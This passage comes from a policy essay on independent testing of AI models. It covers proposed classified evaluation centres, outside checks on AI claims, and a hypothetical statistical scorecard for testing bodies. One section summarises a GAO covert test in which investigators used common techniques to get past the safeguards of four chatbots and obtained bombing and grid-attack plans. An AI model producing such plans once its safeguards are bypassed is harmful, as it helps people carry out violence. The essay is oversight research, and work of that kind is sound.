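3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps the full logs and code.
4. The centre sends the government a classified report. For each standard, it says that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
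5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The model for this is FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. Independent assessors examine a service, and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Liu suggests starting with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. The estimated cost is $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, though Liu says the Defense Department would have to produce firm figures. Even $20 million is twice CAISI's current budget. Liu decides against CAISI partly for that reason, doubting that it has the staff to test enough models within the order's 30 days.

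The proposal would fix a weakness. Another team could repeat a test using the preserved logs, and assessors could give an "undetermined" verdict when they do not know. The centres would also have less reason than CAISI to please developers, because their contracts limit outside work and the government pays them.

They would be less independent of the government. The sponsors of all four centres are agencies that carry out the order, so an assessor who repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about the next contract. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement. That seems right if somebody outside the Defense Department also reviews a sample of their work. The government should also publish how often the NSA's director overrules a centre. Otherwise, the outside assessors could make the process look independent while having little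 effect on its decisions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department instead. The new centre would be further from the NSA, but it would have to build the secure facilities and recruit the cleared staff that the existing centres have.

Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, such as a demonstrated role in protecting critical infrastructure and enough security to keep a model safe. This would cost about $2.5 million and would let a small water company check whether it qualifies.

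### Two checks from outside

Neither of two recent examples evaluated a testing body, but both show how outsiders can check claims about AI while keeping dangerous details secret.

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that the CIA had turned away in the 1990s, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* reports that all four produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. Two produced plans for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in under 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards did respond, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans would work.

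The auditors needed no access agreement because they used publicly available products. They published the overall result but identified the platforms only as A, B, C and D. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), they randomly assigned the platforms to the two scenarios and tested each one once.

One run can show that a failure is possible, but it gives little evidence of how often it happens. All four chatbots produced a plan, which would happen only about one time in 16 if each had an even chance of doing so, so the failures were probably not rare. The results can't show which platform was safest. They also don't show by themselves how much the chatbots helped, since GAO says the information was not new and the chatbots' contribution was speed. Giving the same task to people with only a search engine would help measure that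 contribution.

The results were also old by the time they appeared. The auditors ran the tests in April, but the report wasn't public until 18 November, and the companies said they had improved their safeguards in the meantime. A government tester with a 30-day deadline could not take this long, but auditors could use the method later to check what the government's testers had missed.

In the other example, a second government confirmed a secret finding. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use, but it did not say which encryption. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).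 He would not name the algorithms either. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The companies are withholding their methods.

Whitehouse's statement informed the public while giving attackers almost no help. His agency has the expertise to judge the claim and would look foolish if the claim proved false. But he had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, and Martin does not report how the British had checked it. A confirmation would be more useful if the agency said whether its own staff had worked through the mathematics or only read the American account.

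A confirmation like Whitehouse's suits findings of danger better than reassurances. A specialist who has seen the details of a mathematical weakness can check whether it exists, but an ally asked to confirm that a model is safe would have to repeat much of the testing.

Even when a finding is valid, officials can disagree about how much it matters. The NSA and two other American agencies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA separately urged the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Britain kept its existing deadlines. These positions are compatible, since a breach of the most sensitive networks would do the most harm, but outsiders can't judge whether the response fits the danger. The companies' plan to switch their systems by mid-2027 is a clue that the danger is serious, since firms seldom go to that expense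 over something they consider trivial.

### A yearly scorecard

Suppose a testing body completes 20 classified assessments in a year, which is within the range Liu suggests. Cleared reviewers regrade ten of them, chosen at random, against the written standards. Each assessment also contains one forecast, and outsiders with clearance decide what happened. An independent interviewer questions developers and officials separately, and the body then publishes only the totals.

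| Measure | Published result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments regraded | 10 of 20 | A fair sample, if the reviewers drew it |
| Met the standard | 8 of 10 | Probably 11 to 18 of the full 20 |
| Forecasts scored | 20 of 20 | No missing outcomes |
| Brier score | 0.22 | Better than guesswork, but unclear by how much |
| Satisfied developers | 5 of 5 | Little, because they have a stake |
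| Satisfied officials | 5 of the 10 who replied, out of 15 asked | Between 33 and 67 per cent |

The totals don't identify any model, company or method, but the public learns far more from them than from a statement that "the testing programme is working well". A combined satisfaction score would have been 67 per cent, which would have hidden that half the officials who replied were dissatisfied.

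A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 11 of the 20 assessments to 18. A random sample can also miss the worst cases. If two of the 20 assessments are seriously flawed, there is about a 24 per cent chance that the reviewers read neither. With only 20 assessments, regrading all of them would be better if enough cleared reviewers are available.

The Brier score is just as unreliable. The testers would get the score of 0.22 if they gave ten events an 80 per cent chance and seven happened, and gave ten others a 20 per cent chance and three happened. A team whose 80s and 20s were perfectly calibrated would average 0.16 in the long run, but its yearly scores would range from about 0.07 to 0.25 through luck alone. One more or one fewer surprise changes the score by 0.03. An excellent team could therefore get the testers' result in an unlucky year.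 Someone who assigned the 80s and 20s by tossing a coin would do at least as well about one year in 17.

Combining three years would give 60 forecasts and narrow the range for the well-calibrated team to roughly 0.10 to 0.22. But the staff, tests and models would all have changed by then, so the average might not describe the current team. The body should publish each year's figures beside the three-year total.

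A testing body could also game most of these measures, most simply by making easy forecasts. If ten of the 20 forecasts gave a 1 per cent chance to events that nobody expected and that didn't happen, and the other ten still averaged 0.22, the overall Brier score would fall from 0.22 to 0.11 without any improvement in skill. Outside reviewers should therefore write the questions, or at least rate their difficulty before anyone knows the answers.

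A testing body could keep its worst assessments out of the count by calling them preliminary, or merge two bad ones into one. To prevent this, it should register each assessment with the reviewers on the day the developer hands over the model. The reviewers should draw their sample after the year ends, so that testers can't polish only the reports that will be reviewed. If the body may answer "undetermined", it should publish how often it does, because a cautious team could avoid being wrong by never reaching a verdict.

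Lax testing would be the hardest form of gaming to detect. A team that makes little effort will find few dangerous abilities, so it will please AI developers and raise no false alarms. Its forecasts that nothing will happen may prove correct for months, and reviewers could even give good marks to a tidy report on a weak test. To catch this, the reviewers should pick two or three of the year's reassuring assessments at random and have another team repeat them with more time and computing power.
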